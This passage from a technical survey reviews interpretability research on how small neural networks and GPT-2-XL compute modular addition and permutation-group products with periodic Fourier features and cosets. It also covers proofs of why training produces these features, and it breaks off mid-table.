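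The network does not need superposition at this point, because it has 512 neurons and its output depends on about ten directions. Frequency 14 alone has 44 neurons for one cosine and one sine. This makes the features easier to find than in a layer with more features than neurons. It also means the experiment provides no evidence about whether linear features would remain readable in superposition.

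### Other training runs and larger models

Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm when they repeated the analysis on four networks with different random starting weights. Each network used its own set of three or four key frequencies, and the predicted waves again accounted for almost all the variance along the corresponding directions. They also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data, and report that every network that had weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a transformer trained on addition modulo 97 had 98.5 percent of its embedding's energy (its total squared size) in five components, one of them a constant.

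The fit varied between networks. One network trained on 80 percent of the questions used only two key frequencies, and the predicted waves accounted for just 63.9 percent of the variance in its logits, even though its test accuracy was above 99.95 percent. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not have embeddings concentrated in a few frequencies. Later researchers named the algorithm the Clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts their finding that other training settings can produce a different mechanism, such as the Pizza.

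Nanda and colleagues thought it unclear whether their method would scale to larger models. Their analysis took a great deal of manual work on a network that needs only one circuit, while larger models use more and bigger circuits to solve much harder tasks. They were also unsure whether all the sophisticated behaviour of large models has an explanation that people can understand. They found it fairly plausible that researchers would recover only fragments of large models and interpret them by analogy with small ones.

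The choice of task also helped the researchers recognise the algorithm, because modular addition has a known mathematical structure that Fourier transforms fit perfectly. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda acknowledge in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the Fourier transforms are specific to this task. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows in advance which change of coordinates would simplify the activations.

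In a later review of the work, Nanda called it a proof of concept that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, but added that people often overrate it and that even this model "has some details we didn't fully understand". The result is a well-supported example of linear features, in which a network computes with directions that its weights define. It gives little evidence of how common such features are in language models.

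## The same experiment with other architectures and other groups

Nanda and colleagues explained one family of transformers trained on one task. Other researchers have since changed the architecture or replaced addition with other operations. Although they could inspect every weight and test every possible input, they still disagreed about which algorithm the networks had learned. The most important question for the linear representation hypothesis is whether the features they reported held up when the description of the algorithm changed.

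### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One version learned its attention weights, as did the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only add information from the two numbers together. Both versions learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles in their embeddings. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the version with learned attention used the Clock algorithm, which multiplies cosines and sines to add two angles. They described a new algorithm, the Pizza, for the version with constant attention.

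The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 and the midpoint of 1 and 5 both lie towards 3, while the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and the midpoint of every pair with that sum lies on the line through 3 and 9. Every other sum has its own line through the centre. The points closer to one line than to any other form two opposite slices, so the network can find the answer by working out which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

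This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are all at the centre, although the sums are 8, 10 and 12. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close enough that a small error can change the answer.

For a frequency with w = 2πk/59, the midpoint of a and b is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

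The first factor sets the distance from the centre and depends only on the difference between the numbers. The second points at half the angle of the sum, and a negative first factor flips it to the opposite side. The network therefore has to double the angle and ignore the flip. Absolute values achieve both approximately, since |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The score for a possible answer c is then approximately

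|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The Clock's score is the second factor alone.

#### Evidence for the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared how the logits respond to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The two responses had an average cosine similarity of 99.37 percent with constant attention and 33.36 percent with learned attention. The Clock should not produce such symmetry, because the effect of changing one number's vector depends on the other number. However, constant attention makes symmetry likely whatever the algorithm, because the rest of the network receives only the sum of the two vectors, apart from a connection that carries the second number past the attention layer. The symmetry is good evidence against the Clock but weak evidence for the Pizza in particular.

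The logits are better evidence. The researchers isolated one circle at a time by keeping only two principal components of the embedding (the directions along which its vectors vary most). For each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The 75 percent is not partial support for the Clock, because the formulas are so similar (they differ by only one factor) that the Clock formula would explain about 80 percent of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly.

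The errors also occurred where the Pizza algorithm would produce them. With one circle, the constant-attention network answered 32.8 percent of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4 percent, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with learned attention needed only three circles to answer every question correctly.

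The constant-attention network also formed three weaker circles, where numbers nearly opposite each other on the main circles lie close together. Removing the weaker circles reduced its accuracy only to 99.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles were more useful early in training.

#### Between the two algorithms

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, the researchers mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock fairly abruptly. Wider networks switched at a larger share. The researchers also thought that some networks might use the Pizza on some circles and the Clock on others.

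Many networks failed the study's test for circles. Among networks that learned the task perfectly, 34 percent of those with one layer passed, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The test is strict because it requires the four largest principal components to be almost pure waves, so a network with Fourier features can fail if a component mixes two frequencies of equal size. But some of the networks that failed had quite different embeddings, including one that arranged the numbers along a line. Zhong and colleagues left the networks that failed for later study, so it is unclear how many of them use Fourier features in another form.

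### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. They grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and examined the neurons' inputs, before the ReLU. For most neurons, the input was close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b excite the neuron most.

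They proved that the phases determine the shape that all the pairs (a, b) form in the space of a group's inputs. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs depend only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). The pairs then lie on a flat disc, and these two sums are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. If the two phases are unrelated, the inputs depend on all four cosines and sines separately. The pairs then lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, where one can still tell a's position from b's.

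In both published networks, two principal components explained more than 99 percent of the variance in a frequency group, and the supposed Clock contained the same disc as the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four types. The two phases were usually close to equal in both kinds of transformer and in a simpler network that adds the two embeddings. Only the fourth type, which receives the two embeddings side by side, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

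The evidence for the disc is strong, but the two kinds of transformer are not identical. The symmetry measure from the 2023 study still separated them fairly well, and an appendix to the new study calls the difference "very strong". Another appendix reports that, with learned attention, the inputs of some neurons already contain a wave in a + b, so the attention layer does a little of the multiplication before the ReLU does the rest.

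#### How the sum becomes readable

The disc describes the inputs to the ReLU. Nanda and colleagues measured the MLP activations after the ReLU and found directions there that give the cosine and sine of the sum, so the new result doesn't necessarily contradict theirs.

On the disc, no direction gives the cosine of the sum. On the clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 and the midpoint of 8 and 10 are equally far from the centre, on opposite sides. Any weighted sum of the two coordinates therefore has opposite values for these pairs, although both pairs add up to 6 on the clock. The ReLU makes it possible to compute the cosine of the sum. When its input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, its output also contains waves in a + b and a − b. The output weights can combine many neurons so that only the waves in a + b remain.

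The neuron for which Nanda published a formula fits this description well. If its input consisted of two waves with equal phases, the ReLU should produce a wave in the sum with twice that phase, and the published coefficients agree to within about two degrees. The ReLU alone should also make the wave in the difference as large as the wave in the sum. In Nanda's formula it is only a third as large, so something else, probably attention, must have contributed.

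Nanda and colleagues' measurements are also closer to the Clock's output than to the Pizza's. In an exact Pizza network, the activation along the direction for the cosine of the sum would shrink whenever a and b were far apart on the circle. The cosine of the sum would then explain about 81 percent of the variance along that direction, whereas Nanda and colleagues found 93 to 98 percent.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, give a description that fits both sets of results, in which both kinds of transformer have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits. They contrast their simple waves with the more complicated ones that Nanda and colleagues fitted to neurons, but part of the difference comes from measuring on different sides of the ReLU. Their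 description is therefore still consistent with a linear readout of the sum, but not with the claim that attention has already placed the sum on a circle before the MLP layer begins.

### Approximate remainders

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by largely the same researchers, proposes a single description for all these architectures. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Among the numbers 0 to 11, only 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. A network could therefore add modulo 12 by finding the sum's remainders when divided by 3 and by 4, then choosing the only answer that fits both.

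Fourier features are well suited to this. At frequency 3 on the clock, the numbers 0, 4 and 8 share one position, so a neuron with that frequency can detect only a number's remainder after division by 4. A set of all the numbers that leave the same remainder is called a coset.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so none of its frequencies puts two numbers in the same position. The paper therefore introduces approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on the circle at a given frequency. At frequency 5 on the clock, for example, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 5 and 7. Each frequency narrows the answer to one such set, and several frequencies together identify the exact number.

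The researchers expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus has suitable factors. With a modulus of 66, networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets. But when the modulus had factors, networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that produce approximate cosets. The researchers found no meaningful difference between neurons with the two kinds of frequency.

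The description also implies that networks need few frequencies. For a modulus of 113, the paper's bound implies that with six random frequencies, the right answer has at least a 95 percent chance of outscoring every other answer by a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of a million, 14 frequencies are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

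Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception, because they use every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and the researchers do not know why. Whether a network uses only a few circles therefore depends on both the architecture and the task.

The approximate-coset description covers so many networks partly because it is very general. Any ReLU neuron whose input is a wave fires along some stretch of the circle, and such a stretch is an approximate coset by definition. The waves are the more informative finding. In most training settings, the researchers could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. Transformers with several layers also needed waves in a + b, but only after the first layer, which is consistent with the idea that the first ReLU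 makes the sum linearly readable.

### Networks that combine rearrangements

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. One element must change nothing, every element must have one that undoes it, and when several are combined in a row, the result must not depend on which neighbours are combined first. The numbers on a clock form a group under modular addition, with 0 as the element that changes nothing. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, called S5, in which combining means carrying out one rearrangement after another. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result. A network trained on S5 receives two rearrangements as arbitrary tokens and has to output the combined one, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

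#### Matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that such networks use a general form of the Clock. Each element of a group can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, these can be 2-by-2 rotation matrices, whose entries are cosines and sines. For S5, they can be 4-by-4 matrices.

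According to this account, the embeddings store the matrices of the two inputs and the ReLU neurons multiply them. The output weights then score each possible answer by multiplying their product by the inverse of that answer's matrix and taking the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the correct answer. For rotations it is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the Clock's score.

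The main network in the study used two families of matrices, the 4-by-4 family and a family of single numbers for parity, +1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The embeddings of the 120 rearrangements could have spanned 120 dimensions, but they spanned only 17, one for parity and 16 for the entries of the 4-by-4 matrix.

The researchers also recovered the 4-by-4 matrix of the combined rearrangement from the MLP activations with a linear map. Removing the directions for this matrix increased the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the directions for the two separate inputs made no difference. As in the modular addition network, the output depended on only a small part of the activations, which accounted for 11 percent of the variance of the neurons tied to the 4-by-4 family.

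#### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 networks on S5 and another 100 on the rearrangements of six objects. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the case of parity, where the matrices are single numbers. Nearly every neuron sorted the rearrangements into cosets. In S5, for example, the rearrangements that move object 1 to position 3 form a coset with 24 members.

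Suppose a neuron helps determine whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to position 5. The first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it moves object 1. The second contributes one of these numbers with its sign reversed, depending on which position's object it moves to position 5. If the first moves object 1 to position 3, for example, the two contributions cancel only if the second moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5. Otherwise, they add up to a nonzero number.

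The ReLU lets only positive totals through, so the neuron fires only when object 1 does not end up in position 5. It fires for 10 of the 20 mismatched combinations and stays at zero for the other 10 and for all 5 matches, so a zero does not show whether object 1 ends up in position 5. Other neurons with the signs reversed detect the remaining mismatches. There are 25 pairs of an object and a final position, and knowing which pairs apply is enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

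Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of both contributions left accuracy at 100 percent, as expected if only their cancellation matters. Reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which detects mismatches of either sign, reduced the loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. They point out that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

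#### Two descriptions of the same features

The two accounts differ more on the algorithm than on the features. A 5-by-5 table can describe a rearrangement, with a 1 wherever an object (row) ends up in a position (column) and a 0 everywhere else. The 25 entries show which cosets the rearrangement belongs to. The table is also a matrix, and multiplying two such matrices in the right order combines the rearrangements. The 4-by-4 matrices contain the same information in different coordinates, leaving out a part that is the same for every rearrangement. So if a linear map can recover the coset memberships from the activations, another can recover the 4-by-4 matrix.

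The logits do not distinguish the accounts either. For the 4-by-4 family, the trace that compares two rearrangements equals the number of objects that both put in the same position, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets therefore gives each answer the same score, up to a constant, as one that computes the trace. This is how Stander and colleagues explain the logit evidence.

The correspondence is less simple for other cosets, because S5 has 156 subgroups (smaller groups inside it, each with its own cosets) but only seven basic families of matrices. Stander and colleagues found that cosets of one subgroup corresponded to different families of matrices in different training runs.

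### Proofs as a test of explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both accounts correctly describe single neurons but do not fully explain how the neurons work together. In their networks, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. Each matrix in the 4-by-4 family rearranges five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, in the same way as the corresponding rearrangement of five objects. In a network trained on rearrangements of four objects, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron.

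Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit for the five vectors needs at least 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that the weights from one input to a neuron have the form they describe if and only if both earlier descriptions of those weights are true.

Their account also explains a puzzling result in *A Toy Model of Universality*. S5 has a second family of 4-by-4 matrices, which combines the first with parity. Networks learn it much less often than the first, although the matrices are the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest set of vectors that the second family rearranges has ten members, so its circuit needs at least 100 neurons.

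#### From an explanation to a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested explanations by turning them into proofs of a network's accuracy, a method from earlier work by Gross and others. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates the margin by which the right answer beats the others in it. The program then sets an upper limit on how much differences between the two networks' logits can reduce this margin. If the margin is 10 and the limit is 3, the real network must also be right. The share of questions for which the margin exceeds the limit is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

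Running the network on all 14,400 questions gives its exact accuracy without understanding how it works. A good explanation should therefore guarantee a high accuracy with less computation. Wu and colleagues' idealised network has the same margin on every question, so the program only has to run it once. They applied the method to 100 networks trained on S5.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
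|---|---|---|
| Run every question | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent, but it was close to 100 percent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. The researchers found that many of the networks at zero did not fit the explanation, for instance because they lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks with no such mismatch, the guarantee averaged 91.7 percent.

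An explanation can be correct and still get a guarantee of zero, because the program has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves open. The coset account leaves much open, including the exact values a neuron takes when the contributions do not cancel. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A high guarantee, though, is strong evidence that an explanation captures most of what determines the network's answers.

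A failed prediction in an intervention experiment can count heavily against an explanation, but a successful one is weaker evidence because a rival explanation may predict the same result. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments of Stander and colleagues on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction.

### What survived the revisions

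Researchers can have complete access to a network and still describe it incorrectly. Each of these research groups could measure everything about its networks, and each found evidence that fitted its own account. Most of their disagreements concern the nonlinear step, in which ReLU neurons turn features of the two inputs into features of the result. This step is easy to misdescribe because the computation is spread across many neurons, and most of what a single neuron computes cancels out later.

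Later work has cast less doubt on the features. In modular addition, all later findings about these networks are compatible with the circles in the embedding and the linear readout of the sum after the ReLU. In S5, all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, including those they could not explain, had neurons tied to a single family of matrices and sensitive to cosets. The coset account challenged the claim that networks multiply matrices, but not the claim that they use a small number of directions.

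The particular features a network learns are much less predictable. *A Toy Model of Universality* reports that 50 networks trained on S5, which differed only in their random seeds, varied in which families of matrices they learned and how many. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda therefore distinguish strong universality, in which similarly trained networks learn the same features, from weak universality, in which networks follow common principles but choose somewhat arbitrarily among the possible features. Their results support only the weak form. The key frequencies in modular addition also vary from run to run, which again supports only weak universality.

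The researchers who proposed approximate cosets conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. They base this on results for modular addition and permutations, and have not tested the many groups in between. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda hope that real tasks might have a "periodic table" of universal features, like the list of matrix families that mathematicians had already compiled for groups.

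## Proofs of why training produces periodic features

Reverse engineering shows that small networks use periodic features to add, but not why training produces them. The reason could be the task, the architecture or the training method. Proofs help separate these possibilities because their assumptions are explicit.

### Weights from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve modular addition without any training. The network has one hidden layer, and its neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Each neuron has a weight for every possible value of a, of b and of the answer c. For a neuron of frequency k, with w = 2πk/p, these weights are

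cos(wa + φ₁), cos(wb + φ₂) and cos(wc + φ₃)

where the phases φ shift the waves sideways. Squaring the sum of the first two gives a constant and waves in 2a, 2b, a − b and a + b. Only the wave in a + b is useful. Multiplying it by the output weight produces, among other things,

½ cos(w(a+b−c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every neuron, all these terms peak at the correct answer and add up. The phases are otherwise random, so the unwanted terms peak in different places and largely cancel. Adding neurons improves the cancellation by supplying more copies of the same waves with different phases, but it adds no new features.

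Gromov also trained such networks and found that φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. At the same width, the trained networks were more accurate than the formula with random phases, because training had arranged the phases to cancel better. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a neuron from a model trained on a more complicated arithmetic task matched one of Gromov's waves almost perfectly.

Unlike Nanda and colleagues' transformer, Gromov's networks generalised without weight decay or any other regularisation, so the need for it depends on the setup.

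### The largest margin

Gromov's formula shows that a network can solve the task with periodic weights, but it doesn't rule out other solutions. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) describe one for the same architecture that is essentially a lookup table. Two neurons handle each question and together contribute nothing to any other, so a network with 2p² neurons can answer every question correctly without any periodic structure. Since the task and the architecture don't force periodic features, something about training has to favour them.

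Morwani and colleagues' explanation is the margin. For one question, this is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong score, and a network's margin is its smallest over all questions. Larger weights produce larger scores, so a fair comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. For squaring neurons and a prime modulus p above 2, they proved that any network with at least 4(p−1) neurons and the largest possible margin has two properties:

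- Each active neuron's weights are cosines of a single frequency, with phases that satisfy Gromov's condition.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

For p = 71, the largest possible margin is about six times that of the lookup table.

The proof shows why mixing frequencies reduces a neuron's contribution to the margin. Averaged over all questions, that contribution is a sum with one term per frequency. Each term multiplies the amounts of that frequency in the weights for a, b and c. The sum of the squares of all these amounts is fixed. If a neuron divides this total equally between two frequencies, each amount falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products add up to only 71 percent of what a single frequency would give.

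The theorem assumes that the network trains on every possible question. It also measures total weight size by adding the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay adds squares. An earlier theorem shows that, as the penalty on weights shrinks towards zero, the solutions with the lowest loss approach the largest margin, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find those solutions.

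In experiments with p = 71 and 500 neurons, squaring networks approached the predicted margin, and each neuron's input weights had almost exactly one frequency. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90 percent of the squared size of these weights. The single-frequency prediction is therefore nearly right for ReLU networks, although the proof does not cover them.

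Margin maximisation explains the kind of feature networks learn better than it explains which ones they learn. The theorem predicts that a network will use every frequency. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding do, but transformers use only a few. Morwani and colleagues also proved a version for S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects, which predicts that every family of matrices except the trivial one will appear. However, the networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* learned different families from run to run.

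### Competition between frequencies

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how training produces these features. Their main network had 512 ReLU neurons and added modulo 23. Each neuron used the same weights for both inputs, so it had one input phase φ and one output phase ψ. Gromov's condition then becomes ψ = 2φ, and the trained neurons satisfied it closely.

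A neuron's weights are random before training, so each neuron starts as a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. For each frequency, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D = 2φ − ψ the phase mismatch. With squaring neurons, all possible questions and very small starting weights, early training approximately follows

rate of change of α = 2pαβ cos D

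rate of change of β = pα² cos D

These equations include no terms for other frequencies or neurons. While the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, so the neurons hardly affect one another's training. The frequencies compete only in that some grow faster than others.

The waves grow faster when their phases match, because cos D is then 1. When the mismatch D is more than 90 degrees, cos D is negative and the waves shrink at first. Training also rotates the phases so that D approaches zero, so the output phase settles at twice the input phase.

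Size matters too, since larger waves grow faster. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned and one starts 10 percent larger. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, it is twice the size of the other, and by the time it has grown a hundredfold, it is eleven times the size. (This assumes that α is √2 times β, the ratio they approach as they grow, and that the weights are still small enough for the equations to hold.)

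He et al. compare this process to a lottery because a neuron's final frequency depends on the random starting size and phase of each frequency. This may help to explain why the key frequencies in other experiments changed from run to run. With 512 neurons, each of the 11 frequencies wins in some of them.

### How noisy neurons add up to a correct answer

Even a perfectly aligned neuron gives a poor answer on its own. With squaring neurons, its contribution to the score for answer c is proportional to

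cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets peaks at the correct answer. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase, and one of them is twice as large as the useful term. If the neurons of a given frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, their errors add up to zero, leaving the Pizza formula with its first factor squared. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

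Adding all the frequencies turns the useful waves into a spike at the correct answer, but the squared factor also leaves two false spikes, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the scores are proportional to 10.5 for the correct answer (8), 4.75 for 6 and 10, and −1 for every other number. As the weights grow, the gaps between scores widen until the correct answer gets nearly all the probability.

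The researchers tested how much the variety of frequencies and phases matters, using 128 neurons of fixed size. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. When they used all the frequencies but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 expected from guessing.

### What is proved and what is observed

He and colleagues' proofs concern squaring neurons, and some of them cover less than the full account.

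| Claim | What is proved for squaring neurons | What experiments add |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron that starts with one frequency keeps it | True while the weights are small | Approximately true with ReLU |
| The output phase settles at twice the input phase | True in simplified equations that ignore approximation errors | Also true of trained ReLU neurons |
| The best-aligned frequency wins | True with high probability if all frequencies start at the same size | Trained ReLU neurons also end up with one dominant frequency |
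| A larger starting size helps a frequency win | Not covered by the proof about the winner | Supported by simulations with squaring neurons |
| The neurons' errors cancel | True if phases and frequencies are exactly balanced | Large ReLU networks come close to this balance |

The proof does not settle which frequency wins when one starts larger and another is better aligned.

For ReLU neurons, the researchers proved a more limited result about a single step of gradient descent. If a neuron has frequency k, the step also adds small components at multiples of k, such as 3k. For very large p, the amount added at the r-th multiple falls in proportion to 1/r². The result explains why the waves in ReLU networks are slightly impure, but it does not describe how a ReLU neuron changes over the whole of training.

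A different experiment suggests that squaring is a reasonable substitute for the ReLU. After training a ReLU network, the researchers replaced the ReLU with other functions and kept the weights fixed. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power. It fell to about 4 percent, the level of guessing, when they passed the input through unchanged or cubed it. A ReLU computes half its input plus half the input's absolute value. When the phases are evenly spread, the half-input terms cancel across neurons. The absolute-value terms remain and, like squaring, produce a wave in a + b with twice the phase.

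The swap is less informative about training because it happened afterwards. Networks trained with squaring neurons were often unstable because a few well-aligned neurons outgrew the rest.

Morwani and colleagues and He and colleagues assume training on every possible question, so their main proofs do not explain how a network generalises to questions it has not seen. He and colleagues studied grokking only by experiment, training a network on 75 percent of the questions. During memorisation, the network also learned to answer its training questions with the numbers swapped, such as 5 + 3 when it had seen 3 + 5, but it failed on all other unseen questions. Weight decay later removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and the network began to generalise.

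### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues produced grokking with kernel machines in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024). A kernel machine predicts the answer to a new question from how similar the question is to the training questions. It has no layers, and it is fitted by solving a set of linear equations rather than by gradient descent.

The researchers fitted a kernel machine, measured which directions in its input most affected the predictions, rescaled the input to emphasise those directions, and repeated the process. When trained on addition modulo 61, the machine answered every training question correctly in every round. Its accuracy on unseen questions stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose rapidly to 100 percent.

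In the part of the rescaling matrix that links the two inputs, each row became a copy of the previous row shifted by one place. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant. Circulant matrices are closely related to Fourier features because applying one to a wave gives another wave of the same frequency. The pattern developed steadily from the early rounds, before accuracy on unseen questions improved. Neural networks with squaring neurons also developed it in their first-layer weights.

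Mallinar and colleagues then transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix. This allowed an ordinary kernel machine to generalise without doing any rescaling itself. Neural networks trained on 17.5 percent of the questions reached perfect accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with untransformed inputs had not done so after 3,000. Neither result required a particular choice of frequencies.

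They also proved that a kernel machine trained on all the questions, with a specially chosen circulant matrix for each possible answer, carries out the Fourier algorithm exactly. The machines in the experiments used one matrix for all the answers and were trained on only some of the questions, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

These results show that the periodic structure can arise without neurons, gradient descent or weight decay. But the task alone is not enough, since the kernel machine failed on unseen questions in the first round, before any rescaling. It also needed a way to learn which input directions matter. The structure therefore most likely comes from the task combined with some form of feature learning, which neural networks and these kernel machines do in different ways.

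Architecture can still affect where the periodicity appears. Huang and Li (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that two neurons are enough to add any fixed number of terms if each neuron applies a sine to its input. The input weights can then increase in proportion to the number, because the sine is already periodic. In such a network, a single direction could represent the ordinary sum before the sine is applied. ReLU is not periodic, so a ReLU network has to get its periodicity from the weights.

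### The symmetry behind the proofs

All these results depend on a symmetry of modular addition. If a + b = c, then (a + 1) + b = c + 1, so shifting every a and every c one step around the circle leaves the full table of questions and answers unchanged. Such a shift changes only the phase of a wave, which is why the frequencies separate in the margin calculation and the growth equations.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that He and colleagues assume that waves matter by splitting the weights into waves at the outset. It tries to derive the waves from the training data instead. Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves, so the split itself is harmless. But it simplifies the equations only because the task has this symmetry, so much of the explanation lies in the symmetry.

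Multiplication has a similar symmetry that is harder to see. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so one can multiply nonzero numbers by adding their exponents. When Mallinar and colleagues trained kernel machines to multiply modulo 61, the matrix had no visible pattern until they reordered the numbers by exponent, which made it circulant. They suggest that in other tasks such structure may be hard to find because nobody knows the right reordering.

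The same principle can lead to different features on a different task. Morwani and colleagues also studied networks that receive a list of values, each +1 or −1, and must multiply a fixed subset of them. The largest margin requires input weights of equal size on the relevant values and zero weights on the others. Some tasks have little structure that a network can use. Gromov cites a³ + ab² + b, on which neither transformers nor simpler networks learned to generalise, even when they trained on more than 90 percent of the table.

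The features of photographs have no comparable symmetry, because any relabelling of cats, cars and wheels would change the statistics of images. Dates in text may come closer to having one. The proofs therefore explain why features are periodic in modular addition, but they are not evidence that features of natural data are directions.

Even in modular addition, the proofs do not test whether features are linear. The networks they cover have a linear output layer by design, and before any training, a weighted sum of the inputs can already give any function of a number, as with the transformer's embedding. The proofs show which of these functions training selects, but they leave open whether a network that could store information in another form would still use directions.

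## How large language models add numbers and count days

The small networks in the last three sections learned only arithmetic, whereas a large language model learns to add while learning to predict text. Ordinary addition does not wrap around, but the last digit of a sum does, so a model could find that digit by placing numbers on a circle. For 36 + 59, it would add 6 and 9 modulo 10 to get 5. It would need another method to tell 95 from 85 or 105.

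### Last digits and rough sizes

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on addition questions with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7 percent of unseen questions correctly. They then applied the model's output weights separately to the output of each attention and MLP layer, to see which answers that layer favoured. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 favoured all even numbers. Most MLP layers also favoured numbers close to 108, the correct answer.

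When written as sums of waves, these scores had prominent components with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, where the period is how far one counts before the wave repeats. All four waves repeat every ten numbers, so together they can identify only the last digit. The MLP layers also had strong slow waves, which give higher scores to numbers of roughly the right size. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves in the final scores were enough to give 108 the highest score.

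To test whether the model needs both kinds of wave, the researchers filtered one kind at a time out of the layers' outputs. The table shows the model's accuracy with each kind removed.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (periods above about 10) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
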